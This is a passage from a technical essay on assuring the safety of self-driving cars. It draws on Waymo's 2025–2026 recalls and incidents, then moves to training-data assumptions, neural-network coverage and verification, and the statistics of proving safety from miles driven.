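Waymo already had the feature for keeping out of the way. The company traced the behaviour to its software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how its vehicles predict what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo does not name a failed assumption, but it is reasonable to infer that its developers expected the feature to work with the new predictions as it had with the old ones, which is an assumption about both interactions and stability. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that driving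 could not have exposed a fault introduced in August.

The first known case, which Waymo found by monitoring its fleet, came on 22 September, about a week after the wide release. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA learned from a media report about an event that had happened in Atlanta on the same day, in which a car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past children who were getting off. The two accounts may describe one event, though the car only slowed in the first and stopped in the second. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before, and opened an investigation on 17 October.

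In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses and found the fault. The company decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its usual schedule, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known event, and the fleet had driven about 16 million miles at the rate NHTSA gives. Waymo reported to NHTSA 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

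The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. On 24 November Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, wrote to Waymo about the incidents on behalf of NHTSA's defects office, asking whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo announced the recall three days later and said that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. It refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

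After Waymo's fix, the software no longer gives clearing the way priority over staying stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals, so the car should not start moving because it mistakenly predicts that it is blocking someone. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but it does not say whether it corrected the predictions themselves, which other features of the car may use.

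### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Less than two months after the update, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, the bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

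Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed. The bus's own cameras recorded the cars that passed it, and the school district reported the incident.

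The assumption, again inferred, is that a person looking at the scene will answer a simple question correctly, so the car can safely act on one answer. The NTSB's account does not explain the agent's mistake or show how strongly the car's own software indicated that the signals were active.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a car stops and asks for help 1,000 times when its software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active. If that estimate is accurate, the signals are active 900 times. An agent who is wrong one time in 50 will wrongly say "No" in 18 of those cases and correctly say "No" in 98 of the other 100. Nearly one in six of the 116 "No" answers is therefore wrong. Even a careful agent is not enough if the car treats a single "No" as final. The car could ask a second person, but two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

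### Did the remedy work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator wants to know whether the update made under the school-bus recall was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places the majority after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update.

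This is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it does not by itself show that the remedy failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the update is much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 25 weeks of school, most incidents would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly half. A growing fleet would make the comparison even harder. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

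The public counts also differ. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal, while Bot Mutiny found eight citations from the Austin district in NHTSA's summary. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. A citation depends on someone noticing the car and reporting it, so the lack of citations is encouraging only if police and school districts are still looking as hard as before.

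The January incident also shows that the number of passed buses is a poor measure of whether one particular repair worked. Even if Waymo has stopped its cars from moving off to clear the way, a car can still pass a bus because a remote agent gives it the wrong answer. The danger to children is the same in either case, so the safety case needs to claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus, which depends on the predictions, the order of priorities and the remote agent together.

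### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo describes the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

The weakness was in the software's response, so a better detector would not necessarily have helped. The software seems to have treated slowing down as enough of a precaution. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", so its engineers may have been weighing the danger of the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but the company doesn't say so.

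On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which it lets them drive. It changed their maps and added restrictions for times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This interim remedy did not change how the cars respond to deep water. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

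The interim remedy also relies on the assumption that Waymo can tell in advance where deep water is likely. Weather forecasts and a map of low-lying roads will help with a rainstorm, but not with a burst water main on a dry day.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

After its cars entered construction zones on freeways, Waymo also began by restricting where they could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. On 11 April 2026 a car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction.

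The Phoenix events suggest that the designers assumed the car would recognise a closure sign or have the closure on its map. Waymo says that in the Bay Area the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it gave too much priority to other hazards, the software may have treated a closed lane as free space into which the car could escape.

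The number of cars also matters because seven Waymo cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. Seven human drivers who made the same mistake on one day would probably each have misjudged the road separately, unless the cones were very badly placed. With a fleet, someone has to notice the first error quickly and keep the other cars away.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. Its first report to NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended report of 2 July gives more detail. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its procedures for planned closures and made more remote assistance available. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and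 by 29 June all of them had the new software.

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Waymo recorded eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to documents for a further recall, 26E086 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It also pointed to a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

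The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second halt in California that year. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but at the end of November it still had no final remedy, and its cars stayed off the freeways.

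The safety case for freeway driving requires the cars to stay out of closed lanes, and 11 incidents in about six weeks of autumn are strong evidence that they don't do so reliably. Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, but even with a low overall crash rate, construction crews are exposed to this particular fault. The June update may still have helped, but measuring its effect would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it.

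On the same day as recall 26E086, Waymo filed another because its cars failed to stay stopped for people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind it. A car had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. The software may have assumed that a signal to stop no longer applies once the person who gave it is out of view, whereas a human driver would normally wait. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

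### When many cars ask for help at once

Several of these remedies rely on people who can help a car remotely. There must be enough staff for the busiest moments, and how many that takes depends on whether the cars' requests arrive independently of one another. A power cut in San Francisco tested this on 20 December 2025, leaving about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic signals dark.

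Waymo described the effect on its fleet a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. People in the city could see cars standing at junctions, so nobody needed to search the data to detect this failure. Waymo suspended its service and sent the cars to park or return to their depots.

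A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. In it, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and ten agents each need 30 seconds per answer. The cars send 500 requests an hour, and the agents can answer 1,200. If the requests are independent, about four agents are busy on average, and more than ten requests will rarely be open at once.

When the power fails, each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, more than three times the 1,200 that the agents can handle. Cars stand still while they wait for an answer and send no new requests, so the backlog stops growing when only 300 cars are moving and sending 1,200 requests an hour. The other 700 each wait about 35 minutes for an answer.

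| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per moving car | One every two hours | One every 15 minutes |
| Requests the agents can answer per hour | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Cars standing still for an answer | About 4 | About 700 |
| Average wait, including the answer | About 30 seconds | About 35 minutes |

No car or agent made a mistake in this example. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because that car would get its answer in half a minute. Waymo has not said that it assumed requests would be independent, but it did say it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The same problem could arise on a freeway if several cars enter one construction zone and all need remote assistance.

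Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals with less hesitation, and by revising its emergency plans. In the model, cutting requests to one per car per hour would reduce the total to 1,000, which ten agents can just about handle. The cars would then cross more dark junctions without a human check, and the safety case would need evidence that they can do so safely. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence for this, but Waymo did not publish how many the cars made without requesting a check.

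## Training and test data as an assumption about the world

A team that trains a pedestrian detector on photographs of British streets assumes, usually without writing it down, that every street the car will drive on resembles those in the photographs. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels on the photographs, so the labelled photographs take the place of a written specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cite the slogan "data is the new specification" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

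The safety case has to claim that the data represent the operational design domain (ODD). But *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) concludes that the distribution of inputs to a system as complex as a self-driving car can never be perfectly characterised. The safety case's claim is therefore a design assumption, which evidence can make more or less plausible.

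### What a test score measures

Developers usually keep some of their labelled images out of training and measure the network's accuracy on them. The score on this held-out test set estimates accuracy in service if the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from the operational profile. "Identically distributed" means every image comes from the same distribution, which here must be the one the car encounters in service. "Independent" means knowing one image doesn't help predict the next.

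Bensalem and colleagues write the error rate in service as a sum over all possible inputs:

error rate = Σ *p*(*x*) · *e*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* comes up in service, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With i.i.d. images, the share of errors in the test set estimates this sum. If *p* changes, the error rate changes too, even though the network is exactly the same.

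Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog. The team tests it on images collected in a dry summer, but the car goes into service in a foggy autumn.

| | Miss rate | Share of test set | Share of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 95% | 70% |
| Fog | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.95% | 6.7% |

On 10,000 independent test images with one pedestrian each, the detector would miss about 195 people, giving a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.2% for the miss rate. The miss rate in service is three times the upper limit. Testing on a million images would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate, because a confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for sampling from the wrong population. A change in the distribution of inputs between testing and service is called distribution shift.

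This shift is easy to correct if the team measured the miss rate separately for each kind of weather and knows the new shares, because it can then recalculate the overall rate without retesting. But if the autumn fog is also thicker than the fog in the test images, the 20% no longer holds, and if it snows, the team has no miss rate for snow to use in the calculation.

The assumption that images are independent fails just as easily. At 30 images a second, 10,000 consecutive images cover less than six minutes of driving. If they show 40 pedestrians, they provide little more evidence than 40 independent observations, because a detector that misses a man in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss him in the next.

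In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) used a flight simulator to measure the effect of changed conditions. A taxiing aircraft had to stay within two metres of the runway's centreline, and a network estimated its distance from the line using camera images. A version trained only in clear weather recognised 1% of the violations under an overcast sky. It made no mistakes when the aircraft was within the limit, so its overall accuracy would have been about 95% if one image in twenty showed a violation.

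The clouds can't be the whole explanation, because the same network recognised only 20% of the violations on a clear day shortly before noon. Another version, trained on clear and overcast afternoons but no mornings, recognised 85% to 95% of violations in the morning. The varied training images may have helped, but Asaadi and colleagues tested the two versions in different conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

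### Requirements for data

If data serve as the specification, engineers can at least write requirements for the data, as they do in the third of the six stages of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case of a learned component. Paterson and colleagues, who developed the method, use the example of a detector that must find stop signs within 80 metres of the car in 95% of frames. The data must have four properties.

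| Property | Requirement in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the place and equipment of use | The images resemble those from the car's own camera, and show only signs found on UK roads | A comparison of the two cameras; a search for German signs, which the team removes because the images come from Germany |
| Completeness: the data include the conditions that may affect performance | There are images for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign | Counts of images in each condition; synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |
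| Balance: each class has enough examples | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of images | Counts for each sign; the team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and discards surplus speed signs |
| Accuracy: the labels are right | Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training of the labelling staff; random checks of their boxes |

Most of this evidence introduces further assumptions. Removing German signs still leaves images of German roads, where traffic and most signs are on the right. A detector trained on these images might do worse on British signs, most of which are on the left. Testing it on a few hundred British images kept out of training would show whether this matters.

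To define complete coverage, Paterson and colleagues list three or four levels for each of the six features. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. A hundred images of each would require 172,800 images, many of them in weather that seldom occurs. This is why they use synthetic rain, which is useful only if it affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

A balanced data set, with equal numbers of every sign, helps the network learn the rare ones, but it isn't representative of real roads, where some signs are more common than others. The average score on such a set is therefore not the error rate in service. The score on the verification data, which the network's developers must not see, is not that rate either. Paterson and colleagues want these data to contain more than their share of difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light.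 A high miss rate on these cases reveals weaknesses but not how often they will matter. To estimate that, the team needs a second, representative test set or must weight the results by the operational profile.

Mistakes in labels can also hide failures. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that manual labelling errors may be more common in some classes than in others. If labellers overlook people in dark clothes at night, neither training nor testing penalises the detector for missing them. Random checks by the same labellers would probably repeat the oversight, so comparing the labels with laser scanner readings would be a better check.

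### Counting combinations in a data set

Since a data set can't contain every combination of conditions, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) proposed a weaker target in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*. Experts describe each image by a list of features, such as weather and number of lanes, with a few classes for each. A data set has full *k*-projection coverage if it contains every possible combination of classes for any *k* features, which makes it a covering array of images. Experts can also require more images for combinations they consider important.

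With 20 features of three classes each, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, complete combinations. The 190 pairs of features have nine combinations each, so full coverage for *k* = 2 means including only 1,710 combinations. For *k* = 3, the 1,140 triples have 27 combinations each, which makes 30,780 (the paper has 10,260, apparently an error).

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a detector of vehicles ahead. They used three kinds of weather and five other features with two classes each, such as a straight or curved road. Of the 70 pairs of classes, one is impossible, since a car can't be in the second lane of a single-lane road. They began with five images. Their program repeatedly looked for the combination covering the most missing pairs, and a driving simulator produced a matching image. After six more images, the data set had full coverage.

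Eleven images are not enough to train or test a detector. Full coverage shows that the data include every pair of the listed classes, and an uncovered pair shows the team what data to collect. Full coverage doesn't show that the list of features is complete, or that the rainy images include a cloudburst as well as drizzle. It also reflects little of the operational profile, because an image of a rare pair counts as much as one of a common pair unless somebody sets the weights. Driving scenarios are harder still to cover because events unfold over time.

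### Coverage inside the network

Other researchers have tried to avoid lists of features by measuring how much of the network the tests exercise. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. It was meant as a counterpart to code coverage in ordinary programs, and it distinguished between test sets better than code coverage did. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons.

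Coverage is mainly useful to a safety case if tests with higher coverage find more faults, and most of the evidence suggests they do not. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found the limited correlation its title describes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage scores with the number of faults that different test sets revealed. One of the more advanced criteria, which measures how much a test's activation pattern differs from the training data, correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations.

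Earlier work found that searching for inputs that raise neuron coverage uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based search, which calculates the small changes to an image that most increase the network's error. But in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that the coverage-based search had uncovered. Coverage may therefore help find some faults that other methods leave in place, even if it is a poor measure of how many remain.

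A newer criterion, from 2023, scores a set of tests by how widely the neurons' outputs spread across it. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the team has tested more. The inventors tried to fix this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, it dropped by up to 10.42% when the order changed. The score also has no maximum that would show when to stop testing.

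Kim and colleagues add that coverage is different from fault detection. A small set of very hard images may reveal many faults while exercising little of the network, so a criterion that correlates weakly with faults may still be useful as a measure of breadth. But high neuron coverage then can't serve as evidence in a safety case that few faults remain. Cheng and colleagues doubted from the start that such criteria would help directly, because nobody can assign a meaning to an individual neuron in advance. An engineer can, however, use a description such as "heavy rain on a curved road" to decide what to photograph next.

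### Proofs in place of samples

Formal verification can avoid sampling, since a proof covers every input in a stated range. For neural networks, researchers have usually tried to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the output. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the tool DeepCert to establish how much artificial fog a sign classifier can tolerate. The proof covers every level of fog up to the limit, but only for the images in the verification set, so the choice of images still matters. Network size also limits verification. According to Bensalem and colleagues, methods that calculate approximate bounds work for networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems have millions.

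Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) get around the problem of size in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by replacing the network with a table of its errors. They applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. It works like this:

1. Divide the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. An aircraft more than eight metres from the line or 35 degrees off course is in an error state, which it cannot leave.
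2. Run the network on labelled images, separately for bright and dark conditions. For each true state, count how often the network reports each possible state, and divide by the total to get probabilities.
3. Combine these probabilities with the known rules of the steering controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one.
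4. Run the chain for 20 time steps in one lighting condition. For every starting state, record the probability of an error and of ending in each of the other states.
5. Combine these records by matrix multiplication to get the probability of an error over any sequence of bright and dark stretches.

TaxiNet is much less accurate in the dark, estimating the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network's output was correct for 964 bright images and wrongly showed the aircraft turned to one side for 44. For dark images, the figures were 499 and 621. A controller that acts on these wrong outputs steers to correct a heading error that doesn't exist.

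The next table gives the highest probability of an error over two stretches if the aircraft is at least 90% likely to start centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One error table from all images together | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result an analyst would get without separating the images by lighting. This result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, for the same reason that the average miss rate misled the team with the foggy autumn.

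### Bounding the error when conditions change

These figures apply to sequences that the analyst has chosen, but an operator may not know when the light will fail. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for any order of conditions. Suppose the probability of an error in one stretch is at most ε, whichever condition applies. Then the aircraft gets through one stretch with a probability of at least 1 − ε and through *k* stretches with at least (1 − ε)^*k*, so the probability of an error is at most

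1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

This is valid only if each stretch that ends without an error leaves the aircraft in a position where the probability of an error in the next stretch is at most ε. Otherwise the aircraft could drift a little farther out each time until an error became almost certain. The analyst therefore has to find a set of starting conditions (strictly, probability distributions over the states) that every kind of stretch leads back into. A program proposes a set, and an automatic solver checks it.

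The rule works with ε = 0.306 for taxiing in any mixture of bright and dark stretches, which gives a bound of 31% for one stretch, 52% for two and 84% for five. The 52% figure is lower than the 55% in the table because the rule allows fewer starting conditions. For bright stretches alone, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 10% after ten stretches and 63% after a hundred. The bound is not tight, so the true probability may be much lower, but these numbers would hardly justify taxiing in the dark.

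Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated small racing car that steers by laser scanner, with straights, left turns and right turns in place of lighting conditions. An error meant hitting the edge of the track or taking too long over a segment. If the car was at least 90% likely to start centred and straight, the worst-case probability of an error over four segments of the same type was zero for straights, 7% for right turns and 34% for left turns. The probability rose to 51% for a right turn followed by two straights and a left turn, so the order of the segments matters as well as their number.

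For any mixture of the three segments, the smallest ε that worked was 0.74, which gives a 93% bound on the probability of error after two segments. Without left turns, ε fell to 0.13. On straights alone it was zero, so the model has no errors on a straight track of any length. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are highly simplified and that readers should treat the high error probabilities with caution. The comparison between left and right turns is probably more useful to a designer than the bounds, because it shows what to fix first.

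The mathematics is sound, but its numbers come from step 2, where the images have to represent what the camera will see. Watson and colleagues explicitly assume that the condition and the state together determine the probabilities of the network's outputs. Every dark image of an aircraft in a given state therefore counts as a draw from the same distribution, whether the taxiway is dry or covered with reflections. The rule allows bright and dark conditions to follow each other in any order, but it can't account for snow because snow has no error table.

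The model also draws a new perception error at every time step. Suppose the network is wrong in one frame out of ten. If the errors were independent, five frames in a row would all be wrong in one sequence in 100,000. But if a patch of worn paint causes the errors and stays in view for all five frames, all five could be wrong in as many as one sequence in ten.

An error that never occurs in the data also has a probability of zero in the proof. In a published extract from the bright table, 239 images show a centred aircraft turned to one side, and the network never reported the aircraft as turned to the other side. Even if the images were independent, a true error rate of 1.2% would leave a 5% chance of seeing no such mistake. A cautious analyst could replace each probability with the upper end of its confidence interval, but the bound would then be even higher.

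### Are provable guarantees possible?

Bensalem and colleagues argued in 2023 that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is uncertain, and they know of no practical way to get tight bounds on the probability of failure. Testing can find faults but can't show that none are left. Engineers can sometimes argue that a simple, carefully checked conventional program may be perfect, but they can hardly argue this for neural networks because failures are so easy to find.

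The later taxiing proof doesn't refute them. It guarantees a property of a Markov chain, and whether the aircraft behaves like that chain is an empirical question. Unlike testing the network alone, though, the proof uses image errors to calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee instead, with a method in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, because a study of the network alone may miss dangerous interactions with other parts. They then analyse the learned component together with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the system operates. The aim is a statement of the form

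P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the risk that the statement is wrong. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the engineers would be more than 95% confident that the component errs at most once in a thousand inputs.

Bensalem and colleagues' monitor groups past inputs by similarity and draws a box around each group, marked good or bad depending on whether the network handled those inputs correctly. It accepts a new input that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. The engineers estimate the error rate within each box and how often future inputs will fall inside any box. The second estimate matters as much as the first because a monitor that rejected every input would be safe but useless. Bensalem and colleagues left deriving a combined guarantee to future work, so in 2023 this was still research that manufacturers could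 not yet apply.

Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools they suggest for the boxes, can be used to estimate how much data is needed. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate, engineers need ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 images. For a margin of a hundredth of a percentage point, they need about 150 million. Sharper methods need far fewer images when errors are rare, but they too require independent samples from the distribution that the system encounters in service. If the share of fog rises from 5% to 30% after the engineers have collected their images, the bound still applies only to the error rate at 5% fog.

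## What can be inferred from miles driven on public roads

A fleet that already carries passengers gets a representative sample because every mile it drives is service. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) describes such driving as a random sequence of concrete scenarios drawn from the operational profile. Testers don't have to list the scenarios or estimate how common they are, because conditions such as wet roads appear in the sample as often as they do in service.

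The usual statistical model also assumes that a failure is equally likely in every mile and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. A failure can be a death, an injury or any other event the analyst counts. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions, though they still consider the model a useful approximation. As with test images, the result applies only to the profile that the cars sampled.

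### The failure-free distance

Suppose failures occur at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. If that chance is only 5% and the car nevertheless has a clean record, then either it was lucky or its true rate is below *r*. Setting the chance equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the desired confidence, and solving for *n* gives

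*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the distance is three divided by the rate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to the human fatality rate in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

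A more recent rate comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In the urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice, and partly because it excludes freeways, which are safer per mile than other roads.

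| What the fleet must match | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| Fatal-crash involvements in Waymo's areas, 2021–24 | 2.2 | 136 million | 1.3 years |
| US reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| US reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million | Under a week |

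Waymo was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. It has since reported more than four million a week, which would cut the 2.6 years to about 16 months.

The software changes in less than 16 months. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. If nobody died in those miles, the formula would show with 95% confidence only that the release caused fewer than 17 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 15 times the human rate. An analyst can add the miles driven by earlier releases, but only by assuming that each update left the car at least as safe as before.

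Requiring a perfect record also fails many cars that are safer than the human benchmark. A car exactly as safe as the benchmark has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs, the fleet can still support the same claim by reaching a total of 435 million miles without a second. With two deaths, the required total is 578 million miles.

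### Comparing the car with human drivers

The failure-free distance is a minimum. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The standard deviation of a random count is roughly its square root, so a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

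Showing a modest improvement takes about as long. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over 11.3 billion miles and the fleet about 99. The difference of 25 is two and a half times the random variation in the fleet's count, which is about 10. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 95% confidence level. At four million miles a week, the fleet would need 54 years to drive that distance. If the improvement is 5%, it needs 215 billion miles.

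Even these distances are optimistic, because the calculation treats the human fatality rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, so it would keep changing while a fleet spent decades on the comparison.

Large improvements are much easier to detect. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of recording no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which would be enough to show that it was safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving them before release, and that still seems right. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles, but it was already carrying the public for most of them.

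### Why a clean record supports only a modest claim

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier and with stricter targets. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing cannot establish such a low rate.

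Their argument is Bayesian. The analyst begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before testing, and updates it as the results come in. Suppose the analyst starts with no preference among failure rates. After *n* miles without a failure, the probability that the next *m* miles will also be free of failures is

*n*/(*n* + *m*)

After 275 million clean miles, the chance of another 275 million is therefore 50%, and the chance of another billion is 22%. To be 95% sure that the next 10 million miles will be clean, the analyst first needs 190 million clean miles. A clean record thus supports predictions over fewer miles than it contains, but a claim of very high reliability covers far more.

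An analyst who begins with a strong belief that the system is reliable can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that conclusion's strength comes from the belief. Littlewood and Strigini looked at possible grounds for such a belief, including experience with earlier products and a careful development process, and did not find enough to justify it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers know something about a car's safety before it reaches the road, from design reviews, simulation and earlier versions. This knowledge is hard to express as a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend a particular distribution, and its shape can determine the conclusion drawn from the miles driven.

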